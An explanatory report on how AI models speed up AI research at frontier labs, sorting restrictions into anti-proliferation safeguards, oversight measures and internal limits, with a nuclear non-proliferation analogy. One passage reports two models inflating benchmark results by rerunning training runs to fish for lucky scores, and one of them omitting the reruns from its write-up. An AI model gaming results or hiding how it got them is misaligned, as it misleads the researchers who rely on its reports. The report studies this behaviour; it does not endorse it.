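# Anti-proliferation safeguards and real limits on self-accelerating AI development

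## Two kinds of restriction on self-accelerating AI research

In self-accelerating AI research, AI systems do part of the work, so improving them can speed up the search for the next improvement. The leading AI companies already work this way to some degree, using their models to write code, run experiments and check results for the teams building the successor models. Companies, their employees and legislators have proposed many ways to control this process. The restrictions among these proposals either keep outsiders (customers, rivals, thieves) away from a company's models or limit the company itself.

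Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes filters that block customers from using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI. It also records that Anthropic's staff had been using the underlying model extensively in their daily research and engineering. The company said it was worried that it might speed up other developers who lack matching safeguards. The filters address that worry but do not slow Anthropic's own work.

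Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse in a reply that Fortune (2026) quoted. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else would get access. Howard thought this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival with access could overtake the leader, and the leader could continue with its second-best model. Still, Howard's rule would restrict the leading lab, which the customer filter does not do.

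### Models, weights and the research loop

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model without the filters its developer put around it. Distillation is a less direct way to get a model's abilities. A developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which requires only access to the stronger model, not a copy of its weights. Labs also distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

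Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, often before public release and sometimes without one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that frontier labs often use new models for AI research before releasing them to the public.

In automated AI research, AI systems design, code, run and judge the experiments that improve AI systems. The research can be partly or fully automated. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly by job. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, and fix bugs. Research scientists form hypotheses, choose which experiments get computing power, and interpret unexpected results. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. Under full automation, AI systems would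 drive the whole process.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI model helps to build a better successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the mid-1960s, reasoning that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could also design better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the term should cover not only a single program rewriting its own code but also loops that run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computers together. On this reading, a process is recursive self-improvement if the gains from each round add to the capacity for the next. A rising share of AI work in a lab is therefore not proof of a loop, since the lab could automate much of its coding without getting better at improving the next model.

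Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts 1,250 papers partly by how far the loop is closed, from systems with a human in the loop to systems with none. Weak loops, in which people still do much of the work, are arguably running already, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Full recursive self-improvement needs no human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is possible but not inevitable, though by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The evaluation organisation METR has since estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously had in two, as Salvaggio reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Anyone who writes a rule against recursive self-improvement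 has to pick a point on this range and find a way to measure it.

### Safeguards, oversight and limits

Measures meant to manage automated AI research fall into three classes:

- An **anti-proliferation safeguard** keeps people outside a lab from using, copying or stealing its models or methods. A filter on customers' requests is one, and so is a hardened server that holds the weights. The name comes from nuclear policy, where non-proliferation means keeping weapons from spreading to more states.
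- An **oversight measure** records, tests or reports on a lab's own use of AI without itself slowing it. A duty to report incidents belongs here.
- An **internal limit** makes a lab's own AI research slower than the lab could otherwise make it. Examples are a cap on research compute (the computing power that goes to experiments, AI research agents and training) and a waiting period before a new model may help to improve later ones.

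This section groups restrictions by their effect because their labels are a poor guide to what they do. "Pacing", for instance, means deliberately moderating how fast the most capable models are developed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, pointed out in an August 2026 assessment that the word is vague enough to cover many policies. Once the riskiest automated research crossed a set threshold, IFP's own version would move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or wider use of existing models. IFP added that AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

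A lab can be faster than it was last year and still be slower than it could have been, so any test for an internal limit has to compare the lab's speed with what it would have been without the limit.

### Three questions for any proposed limit

A measure is an internal limit if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does it apply to the lab's own use of AI?
2. Does it cut an input to research or delay a step, compared with what the lab would otherwise do?
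3. Does it still hold when the lab would rather not comply?

The inputs in the second question include computing power, researchers' time and access to the best available model. The steps include starting a large training run and putting a new model to work on research. The comparison is with the lab's real plans, so a promise not to do something the lab never intended to do, or had no means of doing, changes nothing.

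The question about unwilling compliance matters because the pressure to cheat or withdraw will be greatest when a limit starts to put a lab at a disadvantage. Anthropic describes the incentive to defect quietly from a pause as enormous, since whoever continues while the others stop could take the lead. A delay that a lab imposes on itself and can cancel alone does slow research for as long as the lab keeps to it, but nobody outside the lab can count on it, including a rival deciding whether to slow down too.

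Consider an invented lab with 100,000 AI chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 40,000 do research.

Suppose first that the lab bans customers in certain foreign countries. The ban does not apply to the lab's own use, so it is an anti-proliferation safeguard. It might speed up the lab's research. If the banned customers had been using 6,000 chips and the lab moves those chips to research, its research compute rises by 15%. But the lost sales leave less money for new chips, so the overall effect on the lab's pace could go either way, and nobody designed the ban to control it.

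Suppose the lab logs all internal use of AI, including every instruction an employee gives a model and every experiment an AI agent starts. This is an oversight measure. It applies to the lab itself, but the researchers still run the same experiments on the same chips on the same day, and keeping the log takes them almost no effort. Making the log compulsory, with heavy fines for gaps, would make it more reliable but would not slow the research.

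By contrast, a rule that idles half the research computers, say 20,000 chips, takes away an input the lab would have used. The rule has no effect if a power shortage had already idled those chips, or if the lab replaces them with 20,000 chips taken from customer service. Otherwise, the third question is who can lift the restriction. An order from the chief executive fails this test because the chief executive can revoke it the next morning. A legal duty passes if inspectors can check the machines and the penalty exceeds what the lab would gain by cheating. Research would probably slow by less than half, since the lab would drop its least promising experiments first.

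One measure can fall in two classes. If an outside reviewer must read the log before any new model may work on research, the log is still oversight, and the wait for the review is an internal limit if the lab cannot skip it. Strict security around model weights protects them from theft, but it may also slow the lab's own researchers. In such cases it helps to ask how much delay the measure causes, and whether anyone could remove the delay and keep the rest.

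A measure that fails the test can still be useful. IFP recommends action against distillation, better protection of weights and tighter controls on chip exports to extend the US lead and gain time to manage the risks of automated research. The argument is reasonable, but a longer lead slows research only if the leader uses it to slow down, by choice or under compulsion. Anthropic warns that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. If that is right, a lab may accept an internal limit only when controls on outsiders protect its position. Oversight also supports such limits, since an inspector cannot enforce a cap on computing power without knowing how much the lab is using.

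### Why the pace inside a lab worries researchers

Toner and colleagues name two main dangers. The first is that people understand and control less of the research as AI takes over more of it. The second is that if progress speeds up, researchers, executives and governments have less time to notice and respond to a dangerous ability or a badly behaved model. Both make safety work harder, because the tests and safeguards for one model have to be ready before the next arrives. For example, IFP says countermeasures against an engineered virus might take longer to develop than the AI capability that helped make it. Both groups also worry about power, because a lab whose internal models are far ahead of anything the public can use could gain a large advantage over everyone else.

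Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it appears in 17 of the transcripts, and concentration of power comes up in six.

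The same people were much less sure that progress would be explosive. In 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power, which came up in 11. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Yet only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Academics were more sceptical, while people at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path. Lab researchers attributed this difference to having seen the progress first-hand. Sceptics replied that labs depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate.

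These numbers come from 25 people and cannot be generalized to the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, did not sample at random, and found some participants through referrals. The interviews also predate the models of 2026, but the doubts have persisted. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open the possibility that the process fizzles out because good feedback cannot be scaled up fast enough, or that each further round takes rapidly growing resources. Bottlenecks can also limit the speedup. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the pace. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can dismiss the other's best examples as temporary obstacles or as the last of the easy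 gains.

The interviewees disagreed about remedies. Some wanted red lines, thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Others objected that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less it corresponds to the danger it is meant to represent. Almost all favoured transparency, which is a form of oversight and would not by itself slow anyone down.

Their expectations about access matter at least as much for the choice of measures. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. (The study's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of 25 participants expected such models to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.) The most common reason, in 12 transcripts, was that release would help competitors. Ten mentioned the trade-off in the invented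 lab above, where a chip that serves customers is not available for research. If the half who expected internal use are right, the models that matter most will have no customers, so filters on customers would barely affect them.

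## How AI models speed up AI research, and where a limit could act

A lab can use its best model to help develop the next one, even if only its own staff have access to it. People or AI agents think of a change, write the code for it, run an experiment and judge the result. The changes that worked go into a large training run, and the lab gives the new model to its researchers, who use it to repeat the process. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has listed over sixty more detailed tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The simpler breakdown here is enough to show what resources each step uses and where a rule could slow it.

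### One turn of the loop

A turn begins with an idea, such as a new way to filter training data. Ideas take human labour and, increasingly, AI labour, meaning the work of AI agents running on the lab's chips. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so the harder part is choosing among them. To test how well its models choose, the company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in the wrong direction. It gave a model the session up to that point and asked for a next step. A second model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The test favours the models because the human choice had room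 for improvement in every case. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

Next, someone has to turn the idea into working code. AI has taken over more of this step than of any other. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, a job Anthropic would normally expect to take two to three days. Code also needs review before it joins the shared codebase, and people at Anthropic can no longer review it as fast as Claude and its users produce it. The company has added an automated reviewer. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third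 of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

The experiment itself usually trains or adjusts a model, often a small one, to see whether the idea helps. Its main input is compute, though skilled labour can make the compute go further. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. They do show that models have improved quickly at a task with a fixed goal and a clear score.

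A person or an AI must then judge whether the result is real and worth building on. This often takes more experiments to rule out luck. Changes that pass go into the training run for the next large model. That run needs a great deal of compute and comparatively little labour.

A new model contributes to the work on its successor only once the lab deploys it internally, for its own researchers to use. Every earlier step in the process then gets better AI labour, but the agents that supply it compete with experiments for the same chips. Any tests the lab requires before internal deployment take up evaluators' time and delay that deployment.

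### What code counts and staff estimates leave out

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a count of lines measures quantity, not quality. The count also doesn't separate work that people would have done anyway from work that nobody would have done without AI. Anthropic puts in the second group over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same, but since nobody would have done it, the fixes did not save anyone four years of work. A line count also doesn't measure whether the code improved the next model or had to wait for chips to run on.

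Staff estimates have other faults. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speedup. Speedup can also overstate the value AI adds, because AI changes which tasks people take on. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, it asked how much more value they created with AI. A researcher might now build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken too long to bother with. AI saves many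 hours compared with building it by hand, but the dashboard may add little to the research.

### Whole projects

In tests, AI agents do worse on complete research projects than on single steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. Because the original papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

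The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed the literature. Nine of 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the human authors but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

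*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper on that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

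Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol omitted them from its write-up. A lab that used such agents would have to check everything they produced, which would add to human reviewers' work. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, remains a bottleneck.

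Anthropic's agents did much better when they worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score was the share of a performance gap that the supervision recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so these agents always knew whether they were getting closer, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS test had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

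The more a lab's progress comes from open-ended research, the more that weakness holds it back. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how large that share is. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a lab could speed up a great deal while its models still had poor research judgement. The two outside tests cover three research questions in total, and the models have advanced since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

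### Why doubling researchers' output does not double progress

Forecasts of how fast AI would improve once it did its own research often borrow an equation from the economics of growth. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is:

growth rate of S = R / S^β, with R = L^(1−α) × C^α

- S is software efficiency, the amount of capability a lab gets from each unit of training compute. If S doubles, the lab can train an equally good model with half the computing. The growth rate of S is its proportional increase per year.
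- R is research effort, which combines L, the labour of people and AI agents, with C, the compute available for experiments.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The higher it is, the less a lab gains from extra researchers alone.
- S^β is the difficulty term. When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. If β were 0.5, a fourfold rise in S would double the difficulty, and the same effort would then produce half the growth rate.

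Suppose that AI tools double what every researcher gets done, while the number of chips stays the same. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which α is 0.45. With that value, research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 46%, because researchers have twice as many ideas to test on the same number of chips.

Progress in the models' capability would speed up even less, because it depends on training compute as well as software. If better software had accounted for 60% of the lab's progress and larger training runs for the other 40%, overall progress would speed up by about 28%. This gain would fade unless labour or compute kept growing faster than before, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

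### How much faster one lab has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure the whole loop of AI speeding up AI research at a frontier lab. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

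METR's main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate is the basis for the claim that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

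Other reasonable ways of calculating the estimate give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as one jump on an otherwise steady trend, but that the unreleased ones make that reading hard to maintain. All these figures are for well-specified tasks. METR is unsure how well they apply to messier work, and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

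METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, a lab with no AI help would slow from 1.9 times its old pace to about 1.2 times. This is a rough ceiling on what a limit on AI use could achieve, though the drop might be larger because people would be left with the harder problems. A rule that took away only the newest model would slow the lab less.

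Doubling the pace of AI progress, which is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses the growth law to estimate that boost. To double overall progress without faster growth in training compute, software would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. After several months, with the easier ideas running out faster, Cotra puts the necessary boost at perhaps ten times, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but they explain how a large speedup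 in researchers' daily work can accompany a much smaller one in model progress.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a lab also uses compute for experiments. Once AI makes researchers more productive, the lab has a strong reason to buy them more chips, and part of the speedup comes from those chips. In Tadepalli's model, a fourfold rise in labour alone would raise research effort by a factor of about 2.1, while a fourfold rise in both labour and compute would raise it by a factor of 4. By this calculation, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is less than half, which Tadepalli concludes favours rules that restrict research compute. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, and does not settle how to assign credit when AI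 is the reason for buying the chips.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". These redactions, meant as a safeguard against rivals, also made the oversight of Anthropic less useful to everyone else. Midway through the review, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions.

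### Would scarce chips prevent a software explosion?

In a software-only explosion, AI research would keep speeding up without new chips, because better software would yield more and better AI researchers, who would improve the software faster still. If compute C is fixed and AI does all the research, labour L in the growth law grows in proportion to S, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. The growth rate of S then varies as S^(1−α−β), so it rises over time if α + β is less than 1 and falls if α + β is greater than 1. With β at 0.5, progress would accelerate if α were 0.3 and slow down if α were 0.6.

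People who expect a bottleneck can object that even this equation overstates the effect of extra labour, because it assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute. Labs may be able to test some ideas only in training runs of a certain size. In that case, the number of chips limits how many such ideas a lab can test in a year, and adding researchers doesn't raise that limit. A shortage of computing power was the most common technical reason for doubt among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed.

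The usual reply is that AI researchers would need less compute for each result because they could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and rely more on small models. Anthropic's test with the training code shows how much waste a model can sometimes remove. But small experiments can give misleading results. In the company's safety project, the method that recovered 97% of the gap did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

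Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a company that keeps adding chips is a poor test of what would happen without new ones. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

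If AI research depends heavily on compute, a software explosion is less likely, and cutting a lab's compute would slow it a great deal. If labour can largely replace compute, an explosion is more likely, and the same cut would do less to prevent it. A cap on compute is therefore weakest in the case where people would most want it to work. Anthropic expects compute to become important again once AI systems do all the research, because the pace would then depend on the chips available and on how quickly the systems found ways to use them better.

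### Where a limit could act

A rule can act on the loop at four points: which model may do research, how much compute research may use, when a large training run may start, and how much review the work needs before it goes ahead. Jeremy Howard's proposal to keep the top lab's best model away from frontier work acts on the first. He offered it as what a lab should do if it really believed in slowing down, but he himself opposes any slowing of self-improvement (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

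| What the rule sets | Steps it slows | Input it holds back | How a lab could soften the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model may do research | Ideas, code, experiments and judging | AI labour | Use the second-best model, which may be nearly as good |
| How much compute research may use | Experiments, the work of AI agents, and training | Experiment and training compute | Drop the least promising experiments and make the others cheaper |
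| When a large training run may start | Training, and the internal deployment that follows | Time | Keep experimenting during the wait and put more improvements into the later run |
| How much review the work needs | Code, judging, and the start of training or internal deployment | Human review | Hire more reviewers, approve work unread, or let AI do the reviewing |

The last column matters because a lab will look for the easiest way to comply. For example, a rule requiring review slows research only while reviewers work more slowly than the agents they check, and a lab could remove most of the delay by having another model do the review. Combining rules would close some of these gaps. If a lab had to delay its next training run and also run fewer experiments, it could not find as many improvements during the delay.

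Keeping outsiders from using a model does not directly impose a limit at any of the four points, because the lab's own researchers can still use it.

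## How the nuclear non-proliferation regime restrained newcomers and exempted the nuclear powers

For more than half a century, nuclear policy has had rules that keep a technology from outsiders but leave its holders free to develop it. Specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, in which more states acquire nuclear weapons, from vertical proliferation, in which states that already have them build more or better ones. In AI, horizontal proliferation would mean more labs with frontier models, and vertical proliferation would mean better models at labs that already have them.

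### The terms of the 1968 treaty

The main barrier to horizontal proliferation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its eleven articles fill only a few pages in the version on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs website.

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet the definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which in October 1964 became the last of the five to test a device. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since. South Africa, for example, dismantled six finished bombs before it joined in 1991. The parties could change the date by amending the treaty, but any of the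 five could block the amendment, because Article VIII requires the approval of every nuclear-weapon state party to the treaty.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. They may still help one another, and the United States has long assisted Britain's programme. Under Article II, the other states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also forbids every party to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or the special equipment for producing it, unless the material is subject to inspection.

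These articles restrict the nuclear powers only in their dealings with others, much as a filter on customers restricts only what an AI lab sells. A nuclear power could comply with all three and still double its arsenal.

In return, Article IV recognises the newcomers' right to nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V promises them cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which were proposed for large-scale digging but later abandoned.

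Article VI is the only operative article about existing arsenals. Under it, each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and achieve nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. The article specifies no number of warheads, sets no deadline, provides for no inspectors, and does not freeze arsenals during the talks. Because the duty falls on every party, each nuclear power can say it is waiting for the others.

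### Inspections and export controls

An IAEA inspection is largely bookkeeping. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with the material itself, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved it between visits. They aim to notice in good time if enough material for a bomb has gone missing. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

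Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty must sign a comprehensive agreement on safeguards, the term for the IAEA's system of checks. The IAEA says this agreement gives it both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear powers are not required to sign one. They have signed voluntary offer agreements instead, which let the agency work at selected civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group. In September 2022 the IAEA counted 181 comprehensive agreements in force and five voluntary ones. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, had agreements covering only specified items.

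Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) says the nuclear powers offered to accept IAEA safeguards to ease concern that the treaty was discriminatory. It adds that the IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in these countries. The offers have some practical use. The IAEA monitors a large stock of plutonium in Britain, and it can seal material there or in another nuclear-weapon state before shipment to a state without weapons. But confirming that a nuclear power's civilian stock is all in place reveals nothing about its warheads, and inspectors have no limit on warheads to enforce there, whereas the same inspection in a non-nuclear-weapon state helps enforce a ban on nuclear weapons.

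The system has also had gaps among the states it was meant to restrain. Inspectors originally concentrated on what states declared, and after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. By September 2022, 141 states had such a protocol in force. At the end of 2024, three non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty had still not brought even the basic comprehensive agreement into force, and the IAEA could draw no conclusions about them.

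Export controls grew stricter after India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not broken the treaty because it was not a member. Seven supplier countries, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and Japan, began meeting in London the following year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common guidelines listing items that members should export to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts safeguards and promises not to use the items for a nuclear explosive. Since 1992 the group has generally required such states to have safeguards on all their nuclear material, not just the imported items.

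The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. They require buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but exempt the five nuclear powers. In 2008 the group also waived this requirement for India, at the United States' urging, although India had kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The waiver did not change the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

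### What happened to the arsenals

The most complete public estimates come from researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation. For the earlier years, the table below uses a series by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament campaign CNDP India reposted as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The figures for the start of 2026 come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a regularly updated estimate by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025).

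| Estimated warheads | 1968 | 1986 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,224 | 24,401 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 9,399 | 45,000 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 280 | 300 | 225 |
| France | 36 | 355 | 370 |
| China | 35 | 425 | 620 |
| **The five together** | **38,974** | **70,481** | **11,677** |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | not in the series | not in the series | 510 |

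The older numbers are less precise than they look, because governments keep most information about their stockpiles secret. The newer estimate puts the 1986 peak at about 70,300 warheads. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) reports new evidence that Britain had about 500 warheads at its peak in the 1970s, well above the old estimate. Corrections of this size do not change the overall pattern.

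In the 18 years after the treaty opened for signature, the combined arsenals of the five nuclear powers grew by about 80%. The Soviet arsenal increased almost fivefold. The US arsenal shrank by about a sixth, but from 1970 the United States was putting several independently aimed warheads on single missiles, a qualitative form of vertical proliferation. The treaty sets no limits on the growth of these arsenals. France and China did not join it until 1992.

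The total has since fallen by more than 80%, and Kristensen and colleagues find that the great majority of the reduction came in the 1990s. That timing fits the end of the Cold War and separate arms reduction agreements between Washington and Moscow better than it fits Article VI, which had been in force since 1970. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*.

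The five states that the treaty permits to have nuclear weapons own about 96% of the world's warheads. Kristensen and Norris calculated in 2013 that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had built about 97% of the more than 125,000 warheads produced since 1945.

### The charge of discrimination

India had objected to this division from the start. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and India argued that the 1968 text did not provide one. The Assembly endorsed the treaty that June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA's bulletin of that year lists India, Brazil, Argentina and France, by then a nuclear power, among the states that abstained. India never signed the treaty. After India conducted more nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister,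 defended them in an essay titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

India had its own reasons to want a bomb, including China's bomb, but the objection does not depend on them. If nuclear weapons are too dangerous for more states to acquire, it is hard to see why a state that tested one before 1967 should be trusted with them indefinitely. Critics add that the treaty gives the nuclear powers what they most want, an end to new competitors, whether or not they ever disarm. The other states had some leverage because the treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but they gave it up in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

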